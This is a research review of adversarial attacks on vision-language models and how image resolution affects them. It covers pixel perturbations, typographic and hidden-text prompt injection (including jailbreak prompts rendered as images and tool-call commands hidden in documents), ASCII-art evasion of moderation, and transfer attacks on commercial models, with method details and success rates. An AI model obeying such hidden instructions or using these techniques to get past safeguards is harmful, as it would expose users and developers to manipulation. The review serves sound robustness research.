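Studies use several measures to limit or report the size of an attacker's change, and these measures scale differently with image size. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel in an image of a digit by 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range, and the software then doubles the image's width and height.

| Measure of the change | 28 × 28 pixels | 56 × 56 pixels | Ratio |
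|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mean squared change | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Euclidean length | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 78.4 | 313.6 | 4 |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a rule for converting between these budgets. If a study allows a change of ε∞ per value and the image has n values, the matching budget in another measure is

$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty \, n^{1/p}$$

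where p is 2 for Euclidean length and 1 for the sum of absolute changes.

Suppose a classifier handles both sizes equally well and fails once every pixel has changed by 0.1. Tests with the same per-pixel limit at both sizes will show no difference. If the limit is instead a Euclidean length of 2.8 at both sizes, the larger digits will look safer, because an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each of their pixels by only 0.05.

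A different classifier can produce the opposite disagreement. For the untrained networks covered by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' gradient theorem, the Euclidean length of the change needed for an attack stays about the same as the image grows. A study with a fixed Euclidean budget would therefore find no effect of size. With a per-pixel budget, the larger image would look twice as vulnerable, because a change of 0.05 per pixel would now be enough.

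The choice of measure alone can't account for the evidence that larger images are easier to attack, because most of that evidence uses per-pixel budgets or mean squared change, which treat enlarged digits evenly. The choice still matters when comparing studies, because an attack at 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of 20.9 on an image of 384 pixels a side, compared with 12.2 at 224 pixels.

### What adversarial training changes

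Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried adversarial training at several strengths on their enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs. As the training got stronger, vulnerability depended less on image size, until the dependence almost disappeared. At about that point, accuracy on unattacked images began to fall.

Among networks of equal accuracy, those trained on 256-pixel copies were about as vulnerable as those trained on the 32-pixel originals, as if the networks had learned during adversarial training to shrink the enlarged pictures back to their original size.

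The researchers assembled about 80,000 real high-resolution photographs, each 256 pixels a side, in 12 classes and also made smaller versions. With adversarial training, the full-size pictures gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the smaller ones. The real detail apparently helped the networks more than the additional pixels helped the attacker.

However, these experiments used very weak attacks. Each pixel could change by at most 0.08 percent of the brightness range, which is about a fifth of one step in an 8-bit image and roughly a fortieth of the usual limit of 8/255. Saving the picture in an ordinary format would erase a change that small. Even adversarially trained networks were easier to fool at the largest image size on two of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' three datasets.

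Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested larger networks with stronger attacks. They trained classifiers on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels in 1,000 classes, with a per-pixel attack budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy, the share of images a classifier still labels correctly under attack, rose when they gave the trained networks larger images at test time. They called this surprising because a fixed per-pixel budget makes the attack stronger at higher resolution. For these networks, higher resolution helped the classifier more than it helped the attacker.

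Other experiments by Singh and colleagues show how much robustness can vary at a fixed resolution. At 224 pixels, a small vision transformer with a basic form of adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 31.8 percent. Robust accuracy rose to 44.0 percent when they started the training from a network that already classified ordinary pictures well, varied the training pictures more heavily and trained for 300 passes instead of 50. It reached 48.1 percent when they also replaced the step that cuts the image into patches with a few convolutional layers, which reduce the image gradually and let neighboring areas overlap.

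Replacing the patch step had an even larger effect against attacks not used in training. In ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, it left robust accuracy almost unchanged at first under attacks with a per-pixel limit (37.1 and 37.6 percent), but raised it from 28.9 to 40.2 percent under attacks with a Euclidean limit. The way a network turns pixels into its first internal vectors could therefore plausibly cause differences that someone comparing two commercial models might wrongly attribute to image size.

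All these gains depend on adversarial training, which the CLIP encoders in LLaVA did not have. The results show that a developer could raise resolution without making a classifier easier to attack, but they do not show that the makers of vision-language models have done so.

### The same language model at two resolutions

Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, ran the most direct test on vision-language models. They combined the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna with each of four image encoders. Two were versions of CLIP, for images of 224 and 336 pixels a side, and two were versions of SigLIP, a similar encoder from Google, for 224 and 384 pixels. All four use 14-pixel patches, so the number of patches rises with resolution, to 729 for the 384-pixel SigLIP.

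The researchers ran white-box attacks meant to cause any mistake, using 1,000 examples from each of two captioning tasks and four question-answering tasks. One attack took a single step, and the other two took 100 steps each. The stronger of those two, Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size as it runs. Captioning scores measure how closely a model's description matches descriptions written by people, and they can exceed 100. The table shows the scores under Auto-PGD on COCO, a set of everyday photographs.

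| Encoder | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 116.35 | 87.07 | 6.32 | 3.33 |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 119.02 | 30.20 | 12.54 | 13.88 |
| SigLIP, 224 pixels | 118.69 | 59.67 | 7.32 | 4.31 |
| SigLIP, 384 pixels | 124.11 | 12.53 | 6.90 | 3.15 |

The paper's main results use the budget of 8/255. At that budget, higher resolution appears to help CLIP, whose score rises from 6.32 to 12.54. It appears to make little difference to SigLIP, whose score falls from 7.32 to 6.90. The larger CLIP did better on four of the five other tasks, and the larger SigLIP did better on three.

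Scores this low can't show which model would have failed first. At both resolutions, every model had lost about nine-tenths or more of its captioning score, so its descriptions had little to do with the pictures. The single-step attack did too little damage to tell the models apart, leaving all four with between 74 and 81 percent of their original COCO scores.

A small change to the prompt also mattered far more than resolution. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues put a random string of characters before the request for a caption, the 336-pixel CLIP model's score on attacked images rose from 12.54 to 94.61. The attack had relied on the exact wording of the prompt, and much of the picture's content was still recoverable. Such a large effect from the prompt makes a six-point difference between two encoders hard to interpret.

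A later study casts further doubt on CLIP's apparent improvement. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked a LLaVA model that had the same 336-pixel CLIP encoder and a language model of the same size. Under Auto-PGD at 8/255, the model scored 6.34 on COCO, almost exactly what Bhagwatkar and colleagues had reported for CLIP at 224 pixels. A stronger version of the attack, which used several reference captions and was repeated on the most resistant images, reduced the score to 1.63. The two studies used different samples and separately trained models, but the later result leaves little reason to think that the 336-pixel CLIP was more robust.

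The figures at 4/255 are more informative because several scores are well above the minimum. They strongly favor the lower resolution. On COCO, SigLIP kept half of its original score at 224 pixels but only a tenth at 384. For both encoders, the lower-resolution version did better on five of the six tasks.

However, the CLIP figures at this budget are unreliable. Under the weaker of the two 100-step attacks, the 336-pixel model scored 18.54 at 4/255 but 22.84 at 8/255. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a competent attack should do at least as well with it. In the appendix, several results for a larger language model with the same encoder are also identical to those for the smaller one, which suggests a copying error.

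The SigLIP captioning scores show no such irregularity, and they fit the argument that more pixels make attacks easier. If sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of pixels, a budget of 4/255 at 384 pixels should do as much harm as about 6.9/255 at 224. The larger model's score at 4/255 should then lie between the smaller model's scores at 4/255 and 8/255, and 12.53 does lie between 59.67 and 7.32. Its score at 8/255 should lie between the smaller model's scores at 8/255 and 16/255. Both predictions hold for both captioning tasks and both 100-step attacks, which makes eight comparisons out of eight.

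The ranges are wide, and the question-answering scores fit less well, perhaps because a sharper image helps the model answer more questions in the first place. The two SigLIP versions may also differ in training, as the CLIP versions do. Still, this is evidence against the view that resolution is harmless, and it comes from a paper that researchers have cited for the finding that resolution makes no difference.

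The paper is inconsistent about whether higher resolution improves robustness. Its results section reports that higher resolution made CLIP more robust to the stronger attacks on most tasks, and that the effect on SigLIP depended on the task. Its conclusion states that higher resolution was not associated with greater robustness, and its appendix notes that the lower-resolution models did better at 4/255. The conclusion is defensible as a summary of mixed results. But it means only that higher resolution did not help, and a reader could easily take it to mean that higher resolution does no harm.

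### Encoders at the same resolution

The same experiments better support the claim that the encoder matters. Under Auto-PGD at 224 pixels and 4/255, the COCO score was 87.07 with CLIP, 59.67 with SigLIP, 5.24 with an encoder trained on labeled photographs, and 2.45 with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. Without an attack, all four scored between 102 and 119. Even if the CLIP figure is wrong, the gap between SigLIP and DINOv2 is larger than the gap between the two resolutions of SigLIP. At 8/255, the difference between encoders nearly disappears, again because all the scores are close to the minimum.

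Using two encoders did not reliably protect a model. Bhagwatkar and colleagues combined DINOv2 with the 336-pixel CLIP and altered only the copy of the image sent to DINOv2. The COCO score still fell from 113.75 to 5.99. Combining DINOv2 with the 384-pixel SigLIP worked somewhat better, but the score still fell from 125.94 to 25.23.

This matters for any defense that relies on giving the model an image in more than one form. In a tiled model, for example, the attacker's fine pattern may not survive in the shrunken copy of the image, but the answer might still be wrong if the language model also receives corrupted tiles. In a real attack, both views come from the same altered image, so the attacker can try to corrupt them together.

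### Tests on newer models

Attacks on newer open models confirm that they are vulnerable but provide little evidence about resolution. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions about photographs. With perturbations of up to 8/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.4 to 79.0 percent and Llama's from 42.8 to 33.0 percent. The two models have different encoders, connectors, language models and training data, so any of these could account for the difference.

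Even the ranking of Llama above LLaVA is uncertain. Fox and colleagues judged Llama more robust because it lost fewer percentage points under strong attacks. At an attack strength of 8/255, however, Llama lost more points than LLaVA and more than twice as large a share of its original accuracy. Llama's accuracy without an attack was also far below the 75.2 percent Meta reported, probably because of a setup problem.

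The attack was weak. LLaVA still answered 51.4 percent of the questions correctly at the largest budget, 255/255, which lets an attacker change every pixel to any value. Some answers are easy to guess without a picture, and the scoring accepted any answer that contained a reference answer or formed part of one, which may explain some of that score. But Malik and colleagues cut a smaller LLaVA model's score on the same kind of question from 75.5 to 26.3 percent at a budget of just 8/255, and to zero with their stronger attack.

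*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) tested four more recent models, including Qwen2.5-VL, which uses a variable grid. The attacks were computed using only the encoder, which contains between 1.6 and 18 percent of a model's parameters. For Qwen2.5-VL, this took about 100 seconds per image, whereas an attack through the entire model had not succeeded after 20 minutes. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, at least 93 percent of the attacks changed the main content of a model's description. These rates are too close to 100 percent to show whether some of the models are more vulnerable than others.

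Success rates varied much more between models when attacks aimed for a particular description. These attacks succeeded on 41 percent of the image pairs with Granite-Vision, 26 percent with FastVLM, 9 percent with Qwen2.5-VL and 2 percent with Phi-3.5-Vision. The encoders of Granite-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision have almost the same number of parameters, so encoder size does not explain the twentyfold gap. Zini and colleagues did not vary the resolution. They also had to adapt the attack to each encoder, so Phi-3.5-Vision's low rate, which did not rise even with four times the budget, may reflect a poorly adapted attack rather than a robust model.

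No known white-box comparison from 2025 or 2026 isolates resolution in a tiled or variable-grid model. Such a test seems feasible. Researchers could take one Qwen model, give it the same photographs at several sizes, and attack each version with per-pixel budgets small enough to leave some scores intact. Because the weights would stay the same, differences in training could not explain the result. Sharpness and token count would still change together unless the researchers also included enlarged copies, which add tokens without adding detail.

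Malik and colleagues' main experiment isolates another factor, the training of the encoder. They built LLaVA models around several encoders, all at 336 pixels, including CLIP and a robust encoder with the same design. The robust encoder was trained from scratch on a large set of web images with captions, with the images attacked during training. Without an attack, the two models scored almost the same on COCO, 121.30 with CLIP and 120.31 with the robust encoder. Under the stronger attack at 8/255, the scores fell to 1.63 with CLIP and 53.14 with the robust encoder.

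Less thorough adversarial training gave less protection. Two CLIP encoders retrained on attacked images, with their outputs kept close to the original encoder's, scored 17.91 and 14.96 under attack. Adversarially training the rest of the model, with an ordinary CLIP encoder in place, left the score under attack at zero and cut the average captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8.

A developer can therefore make a model much more robust without lowering its resolution, and training probably explains more of the difference between models than image size does. But resolution could still have an effect. The SigLIP scores suggest that, between two ordinarily trained encoders of the same family, the one with the larger input may well be easier to attack.

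## The case that the danger lies in what the model can read

A hidden instruction works if the model reads it correctly and then does what it asks, so the chance of success is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reads the text}) \times P(\text{obeys it, having read it})$$

Image resolution affects the first factor. If the danger lies in what models can read, extra pixels matter only as far as they make small text legible. The second factor depends mainly on training, and raising the resolution cap should not change it much.

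### From a labeled apple to rendered prompts

The first attacks of this kind needed only pen and paper. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read and with proposing attacks that use text. CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note saying "iPod", and a dog as a pizza when the picture included the word "pizza", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The note changes the label CLIP gives the object but contains no command.

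Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026), in *SCAM*, tested 99 encoders on 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The encoders had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. The writing reduced their accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. Larger notes reduced accuracy more, and encoders with smaller patches generally lost more accuracy, as one would expect if legibility matters.

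The two CLIP encoders that LLaVA used allow a rough comparison of resolutions. When attacked with handwritten notes, the 224-pixel version was right 40.1 percent of the time and the 336-pixel version 33.9 percent. When the notes were in a digital font instead, the two scored almost the same, at 26.6 and 26.4 percent. Training data made a bigger difference. One encoder design, ViT-B-16, scored from 68 to 92 percent on the handwritten notes, depending on which collection of captioned images it was trained on.

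A larger language model can make up for a weak encoder. With the same 336-pixel CLIP encoder, LLaVA 1.6 was right 58 percent of the time at 13 billion parameters and 85 percent at 34 billion. GPT-4o, which could presumably read the notes as well as any of the others, scored 96.8 percent, so legible text does not mislead every model.

Attacks on chat models replaced the single word with a whole request. *FigStep* (2023) introduced the method of rendering harmful requests as images to get around safety training that had mostly dealt with typed text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) reports that FigStep's attack succeeded in 82.5 percent of attempts on six open models.

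Larger language models may be more exposed to commands than to misleading labels. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) wrote short commands on a single photograph of a tiger. Every model could report the text, but only the largest ones followed the commands. The main experiment used 500 photographs of cats and dogs, each 672 by 672 pixels. Zhu hid a command in each photograph to give a particular wrong answer, then asked the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT to name the breed.

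The letters differed from the background by at most 16/255, which made them hard to notice. With four copies of the command in each photograph, the model gave the attacker's answer 12.8 percent of the time when the font size was 10 pixels and 65.4 percent when it was 20. The success rate declined slowly at larger sizes because larger letters are harder to fit into an evenly colored area. Under the same 16/255 limit, pixel changes computed on related open models produced the attacker's answer at most 11.8 percent of the time.

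### Cisco's test of twelve font sizes

In April 2026, Balakrishnan and colleagues at Cisco published the most detailed measurement of the legibility threshold. They took 1,000 harmful prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection of requests that models should refuse. About 40 percent concerned toxic content or the portrayal of groups, a quarter concerned malicious use, and the rest covered misinformation and other harms. Each prompt used a known technique for getting past refusals, such as GCG, which adds a computed string of odd characters.

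The researchers rendered each prompt as black text on a white image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, in twelve font sizes, and told the model to follow the instructions in the image. For comparison, they also sent the prompts as typed text. They turned off the additional guardrails on the three commercial models. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted as a success any answer containing any information useful to someone with bad intentions, even alongside warnings. The table shows the percentage of prompts that succeeded.

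| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 18.8 | 75.5 | 42.7 |
| 14 | 6.1 | 18.6 | 72.6 | 41.4 |
| 16 | 6.0 | 17.4 | 73.2 | 44.1 |
| 18 | 6.6 | 17.8 | 74.5 | 44.1 |
| 20 | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 22 | 6.6 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 46.6 |
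| 24 | 6.2 | 16.7 | 74.8 | 46.4 |
| 26 | 6.6 | 18.3 | 74.6 | 45.3 |
| 28 | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |
| Typed text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 1.2 percent of the prompts at 6 pixels, 10.5 percent at 8 and 21.6 percent at 10. After that, its rate stayed between 16 and 19 percent. Most of the increase in the other models' rates also occurred by 10 pixels. Small differences between the larger sizes mean little, since the paper reports both 48.2 and 43.4 percent for Qwen3-VL at 20 pixels.

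If font size affects only legibility, the table also gives a rough estimate of how much each model could read. At 8 pixels, Claude complied 59 percent as often as it did on average at 12 pixels and above, and Mistral 92 percent as often. At 6 pixels, the figures were 7 percent for Claude and 20 percent for Mistral.

Claude received the images at full size, because Anthropic does not shrink squares of up to 1,092 pixels a side. GPT-4o probably received smaller letters than the table suggests. OpenAI's rule for that model shrinks a 1,024-pixel square to 768 pixels a side, so an 8-pixel font becomes a 6-pixel one.

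A test of reading alone gives similar thresholds. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), most commercial models read at least 90 percent of characters correctly in clean digital text down to a height of about 5 pixels, but GPT-5 needed text 6.3 pixels high and GPT-4o 7.2. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra read 27 percent of characters and GPT-5 read 11 percent. A newer model can therefore read smaller text in an image with the same number of pixels. In photographs of real scenes, accuracy began to fall at around 20 pixels, so a message on a street sign has to appear much larger in the image than one on a web page.

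Typed prompts succeeded far more often than images with Claude (46.6 percent) and GPT-4o (35.6 percent), even when the text in the images was easy to read. Part of this gap comes from GCG, whose odd strings worked on GPT-4o 76.4 percent of the time as typed text and 4.9 percent as images, perhaps because they exploit the exact sequence of text tokens. But the success rate of ordinary jailbreak prompts on Claude also fell by about half, from 42.8 percent as typed text to 21.0 percent as images. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) found that models also answer harmless questions better in typed form, so the gap does not have to come from safety training.

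Cisco's researchers told the models to follow the instructions in the image. When an instruction is hidden, the model hasn't been told to follow it and also has the user's request to act on. The threshold for reading the text should be similar in both situations, but how often the models follow it may be very different.

### Embedding distance and perturbed text

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict success without attacking the target model. They used two open embedding models, which turn both texts and images into vectors and place matching pairs close together. Let u be the vector of the image and v the vector of the same prompt as text, each scaled to length 1. The embedding distance is

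$$d = \lVert u - v \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. In JinaCLIP, one of the embedding models, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28. The cosine therefore rose from about 0.20 to 0.41, on a scale where 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

Across the twelve font sizes, images closer to their text succeeded more often. The correlation between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the target. Most of this correlation seems to come from the jump at the smallest sizes, since between 12 and 28 pixels the JinaCLIP distance kept shrinking while the success rates barely changed.

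Embedding distance also did not reliably predict which kind of prompt would work. Images of GCG prompts were closer to their text than images of prompts made with TAP, another jailbreak technique, yet GPT-4o complied with 4.9 percent of the GCG images and 38.4 percent of the TAP images. Distance therefore seems to track whether a model can read the text more than whether it will comply.

Tests on degraded 20-pixel text support this. Heavy blur reduced Claude's rate from 18.0 to 0.7 percent and Mistral's from 74.5 to 26.7 percent. Halving the contrast changed the rates by three percentage points or less. Rotating the text 30 degrees roughly halved Mistral's and Claude's rates, although the paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation.

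In a follow-up, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tried to make failed images succeed by reducing the distance. They used open embedding models to compute limited pixel changes, then tried the altered images on the same four targets. They used 50 prompts that had worked on both GPT-4o and Claude as typed text but failed on both as degraded images.

The results for GPT-4o show that reading a prompt and complying with it are separate steps. With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o initially could not read 35 of the 50 prompts and refused 10. After the changes, it could not read 10 and refused 28, but it complied with only one. Claude complied with 14 of the 50 heavily blurred prompts after the changes. When the text was turned by 90 degrees, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19, so the changes may also have made it less likely to refuse prompts it could read.

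The prompts were chosen in a way that guaranteed these two models a starting success rate of zero, and repeating the original test might have produced a few successes by chance. Cisco warns in a blog post that such images could get past filters that extract and check text, but the researchers did not test any such filter. Still, pixel changes can sometimes make text readable to a model that could not read it before, so the threshold does not depend on font size alone.

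### A 4K screenshot under two limits

Cisco's thresholds and Anthropic's size limits together suggest what a higher resolution cap does to small text. This is an inference from two sources, and neither Cisco nor Anthropic ran the experiment. A screenshot 3,840 pixels wide shrinks to 1,456 pixels under the older Claude limit and to 2,576 under the newer one. Text 20 pixels high, measured by font size as in Cisco's study, then has a height of

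$$20 \times \frac{1456}{3840} \approx 7.6 \quad \text{or} \quad 20 \times \frac{2576}{3840} \approx 13.4$$

pixels. The first is in the range where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could read only some of the prompts, and the second is well above it. Interpolating between Cisco's figures gives a success rate of about 9 percent under the older limit and 19 percent under the newer one.

| Font size in the screenshot | Under the older limit | Under the newer limit |
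|---|---|---|
| 12 pixels | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 6.1 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| 24 | 9.1 | 16.1 |
| 30 | 11.4 | 20.1 |

The change would be greatest for text of about 16 pixels, the default size in most web browsers when the display is not magnified. By the same interpolation, the figure for that text rises from about 2 percent to 21 percent. Text of 30 pixels was already legible under the older limit and gains almost nothing. The change also depends on screen size. The newer limit would make little difference to 20-pixel text in an ordinary screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The older limit also shrinks that screenshot to 1,456 pixels wide, but the text still measures about 15 pixels.

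These estimates assume that shrunken text is as legible as text rendered at the smaller size. *Know When to Zoom* (2026), which tested how small text can be before models misread it, broadly supports this. The more a service shrank an image, the larger the original text had to be. But the relation was not exactly proportional, even for Anthropic's Sonnet, which came close. Qwen's smallest readable size rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as the images grew, even though the service had not shrunk them. Small text may be harder to find in a larger image, in which case the calculation overstates how much a higher cap helps an attacker.

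The newer limit also applies only to Claude 4.7 and later models, which may read better or refuse more often than Sonnet 4.5. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested one of them in *Repeat-After-Me*. They added a line of text to images of documents and asked the model a question unrelated to that line. They counted a success only if the model called a software tool exactly as the line specified. The table gives their success rates in percent by font size.

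| Model | 8 pixels | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 19 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 13 | 34 | 35 | 43 | 42 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 76 | 71 | 88 | 82 | 65 | 70 |

The attack success rate on Claude Opus 4.7 kept rising as text grew to 20 pixels, well beyond the size at which Sonnet 4.5 leveled off in Cisco's test. One reason may be that a tool call fails if the model misreads a single character, whereas the model can understand a harmful request with a few letters missing. Larger text may also attract more of the model's attention. Either way, a higher resolution cap could matter over a wider range of text sizes than Cisco's figures suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro already followed the text about three-quarters of the time at 8 pixels, so enlarging the text made no consistent difference.

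Attackers can also make the text fainter so that people overlook it. As Chen, Tsai and colleagues reduced the contrast, the attack's success rate fell from 47 percent to zero with both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85 to 77 percent with Gemini.

### Legible text that models ignore

Once a model can read an instruction, the remaining risk depends on how often it follows it. In Cisco's study, compliance at easily readable font sizes ranged from about 6 percent with GPT-4o to about 74 percent with Mistral. No increase in font size closed that gap. Switching between these two models could change a developer's risk far more than switching to a larger image format.

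*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) tested whether models could transcribe a command placed in an image of a document and, in a separate trial, whether they obeyed it. When Qwen had transcribed a command correctly, it obeyed 3.7 percent of the time if the command was to change the format and never if it was to append something to the answer. GPT-5-nano could report more than half of these commands but carried out none.

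Models followed some commands much more often than others. The researchers asked only for a transcript, but 89 of 90 responses carried out a command to replace text. A transcription test would have counted those responses as failures even though the model had read the command, so a low transcription score does not prove that the text was illegible.

Models also tend to give typed instructions priority over instructions in images. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested six models on 21 pairs of conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image, such as requests to answer in French and in German. All six nearly always followed the instruction in the image when it was the only one. When the two conflicted, they followed the typed one more often, from 2 times as often for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 times as often for Kimi-K2.6. However, these requests were harmless, and an attacker may find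 wording that doesn't openly conflict with the user's request. Agents also raise a separate question, because they can act on hidden text as well as answer.

### When a sharper image hides the message

Higher resolution can also make a message harder for a model to read. ASCII art, which is a picture made of typed characters, can spell out a large word in small letters. In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art* (June 2026), Hua and West used it to test whether models could recognize offensive words built from harmless characters. A person sees the offensive word at a glance, but a model may read only the filler, such as the words "love" and "peace."

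Hua and West used 20 English and 20 Chinese words, eight kinds of filler and ten image scales, from a tenth of full size to full size. They asked eight models to classify each picture's emotional tone as positive, negative or neutral. Because the filler was never negative, they took a negative answer as a sign that the model had read the large word.

Detection fell significantly as resolution rose in 37 of the 62 testable combinations of model and filler, and rose significantly in none. With solid blocks as filler, which contain nothing to read, only one model showed a significant decline. With digits, letters or words, at least six of the eight models did. Across all scales, the models detected 45.3 percent of the words made of blocks and only 6.2 percent of those made of English words.

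The results for Chinese filler words suggest that skill at reading the filler makes it harder for a model to detect offensive words. Two models from Chinese developers detected 69 percent of the offensive words at the smallest scale and none at 80 percent of full size or above. The other six models together detected 36 percent at the smallest scale and between 11 and 13 percent at the largest. Hua and West acknowledge that two models are too few to establish the cause.

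Emotional tone is an indirect measure of detection, because a model that reads a swear word but rates the picture as neutral is counted as having missed it. But an earlier study, *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (2025), found a similar pattern with GPT-4o. When the filler came from poems, the model's accuracy was zero at 1,200 by 600 pixels and 90 percent at 400 by 200, a size at which people struggled to make out individual characters.

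Competing text can make models miss words even without ASCII art. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) used images with two layers of text, one drawn in outlines and the other in shading. People could read both layers in 96 percent of the images at 512 pixels a side, but models read only one. At 64 pixels, people could read only the shaded text. An attacker can also make text that appears only after the image is shrunk, which reverses the usual effect of resolution.

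Enlarging an image does not always help with ordinary text either. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested models on properties of printed text such as font, size and color. GPT-5.2 did best at the original scale. Its score was 4.4 percentage points lower when the image was twice as large and more than 12 points lower when it was a quarter of the size.

Hua and West recommend that moderation systems shrink images before checking them, so that the large shapes stand out. But a system that checked only the shrunken copy could miss an instruction in 8-pixel text that the main model reads at full size, so it would need to check the image at both scales.

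## Do newer models resist transferred attacks better?

Researchers altered images to attack open models, then sent the same images to successive versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, and less often on Gemini 3.1 than on Gemini 2.5, but more often on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. The higher resolution cap that Anthropic introduced with Claude 4.7 does not explain this increase, because the test images were far too small for the old or the new cap to affect them.

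### How a transferred attack works

The attacker starts with a source image, such as a photograph of a dog, and a target image, such as a photograph of a bus. The aim is an image that people still see as the dog but that the model describes as a bus. An open encoder summarizes each image as a vector, called its features, and images with similar content usually have vectors that point in similar directions. The attacker therefore looks for small changes to the source that turn its features toward those of the target. With M open encoders, the search is

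$$\min_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(t)\bigr)\Bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Here x is the source, t is the target image, and f_m is the m-th encoder. The calculation doesn't use the commercial model. Attackers use several encoders because a pattern that exploits a quirk of one will often fail on another. If a pattern works on all of them, it probably relies on something they have in common.

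Most studies in this line of work use a budget of 16/255, twice the 8/255 common in white-box studies. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average image quality equivalent to a typical change of about 10 brightness steps per color value. A person would still recognize the original image but might notice grain in a smooth area such as a clear sky.

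To score an attack, researchers ask the commercial model to describe the altered image in one short sentence, and then to describe the target image. Another language model rates the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds at about 0.5, the rating this second model is instructed to give descriptions of the same subject that differ in perspective or detail. Success therefore means that the commercial model named the attacker's subject, not that it repeated a chosen sentence or took any action.

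The judge rarely records a match by accident. Chain of Attack, a weak method, had a success rate of 0.0 percent on all six commercial models that Wang and colleagues tested. The successes also don't come mainly from image pairs that already looked alike. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CLIP similarity between source and target of 0.475 for successful attacks on commercial models and 0.466 for failed ones.

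It is easier to make a model give any wrong answer than a chosen one. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used three ordinary image classifiers, none of which can produce text, to compute changes to images. The altered images reduced the average accuracy of five GPT, Gemini and Claude models from 79.2 to 47.5 percent. Newer attacks of this kind succeed almost every time on some models, which makes it hard to compare one version with the next. Attacks that aim for a particular subject are more useful for comparing versions.

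### From M-Attack to IAU-FOA

M-Attack (March 2025) improved on earlier methods by comparing random crops of the altered image with the target, instead of always comparing whole images. FOA-Attack (May 2025) matched groups of patches as well as the overall summary of the image. M-Attack-V2 (February 2026) combined several crops at each step to make the search steadier.

*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced MPCAttack, which combines three encoders trained in different ways: CLIP, DINOv2 and the encoder of InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model. The attack also pushes the altered image's features away from those of the source image. When each type of encoder was left out in turn, removing CLIP reduced success the most. Li and colleagues attribute this to the close match between CLIP's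 features and those of the encoders in vision-language models.

Wang and colleagues' PRAF-Attack, from May 2026, also matches features from the middle layers of the encoders. This made a large difference on newer models. In a test with 100 pairs of images, the attack succeeded 69 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 with the middle layers and 36 percent without them. The attack also starts with a coarse version of the target image and adds detail later. Without this step, average success on five models fell from 81.4 to 77.6 percent. The "progressive resolution" in the paper's title refers to this target image, which guides the search, not to the image that the commercial model receives.

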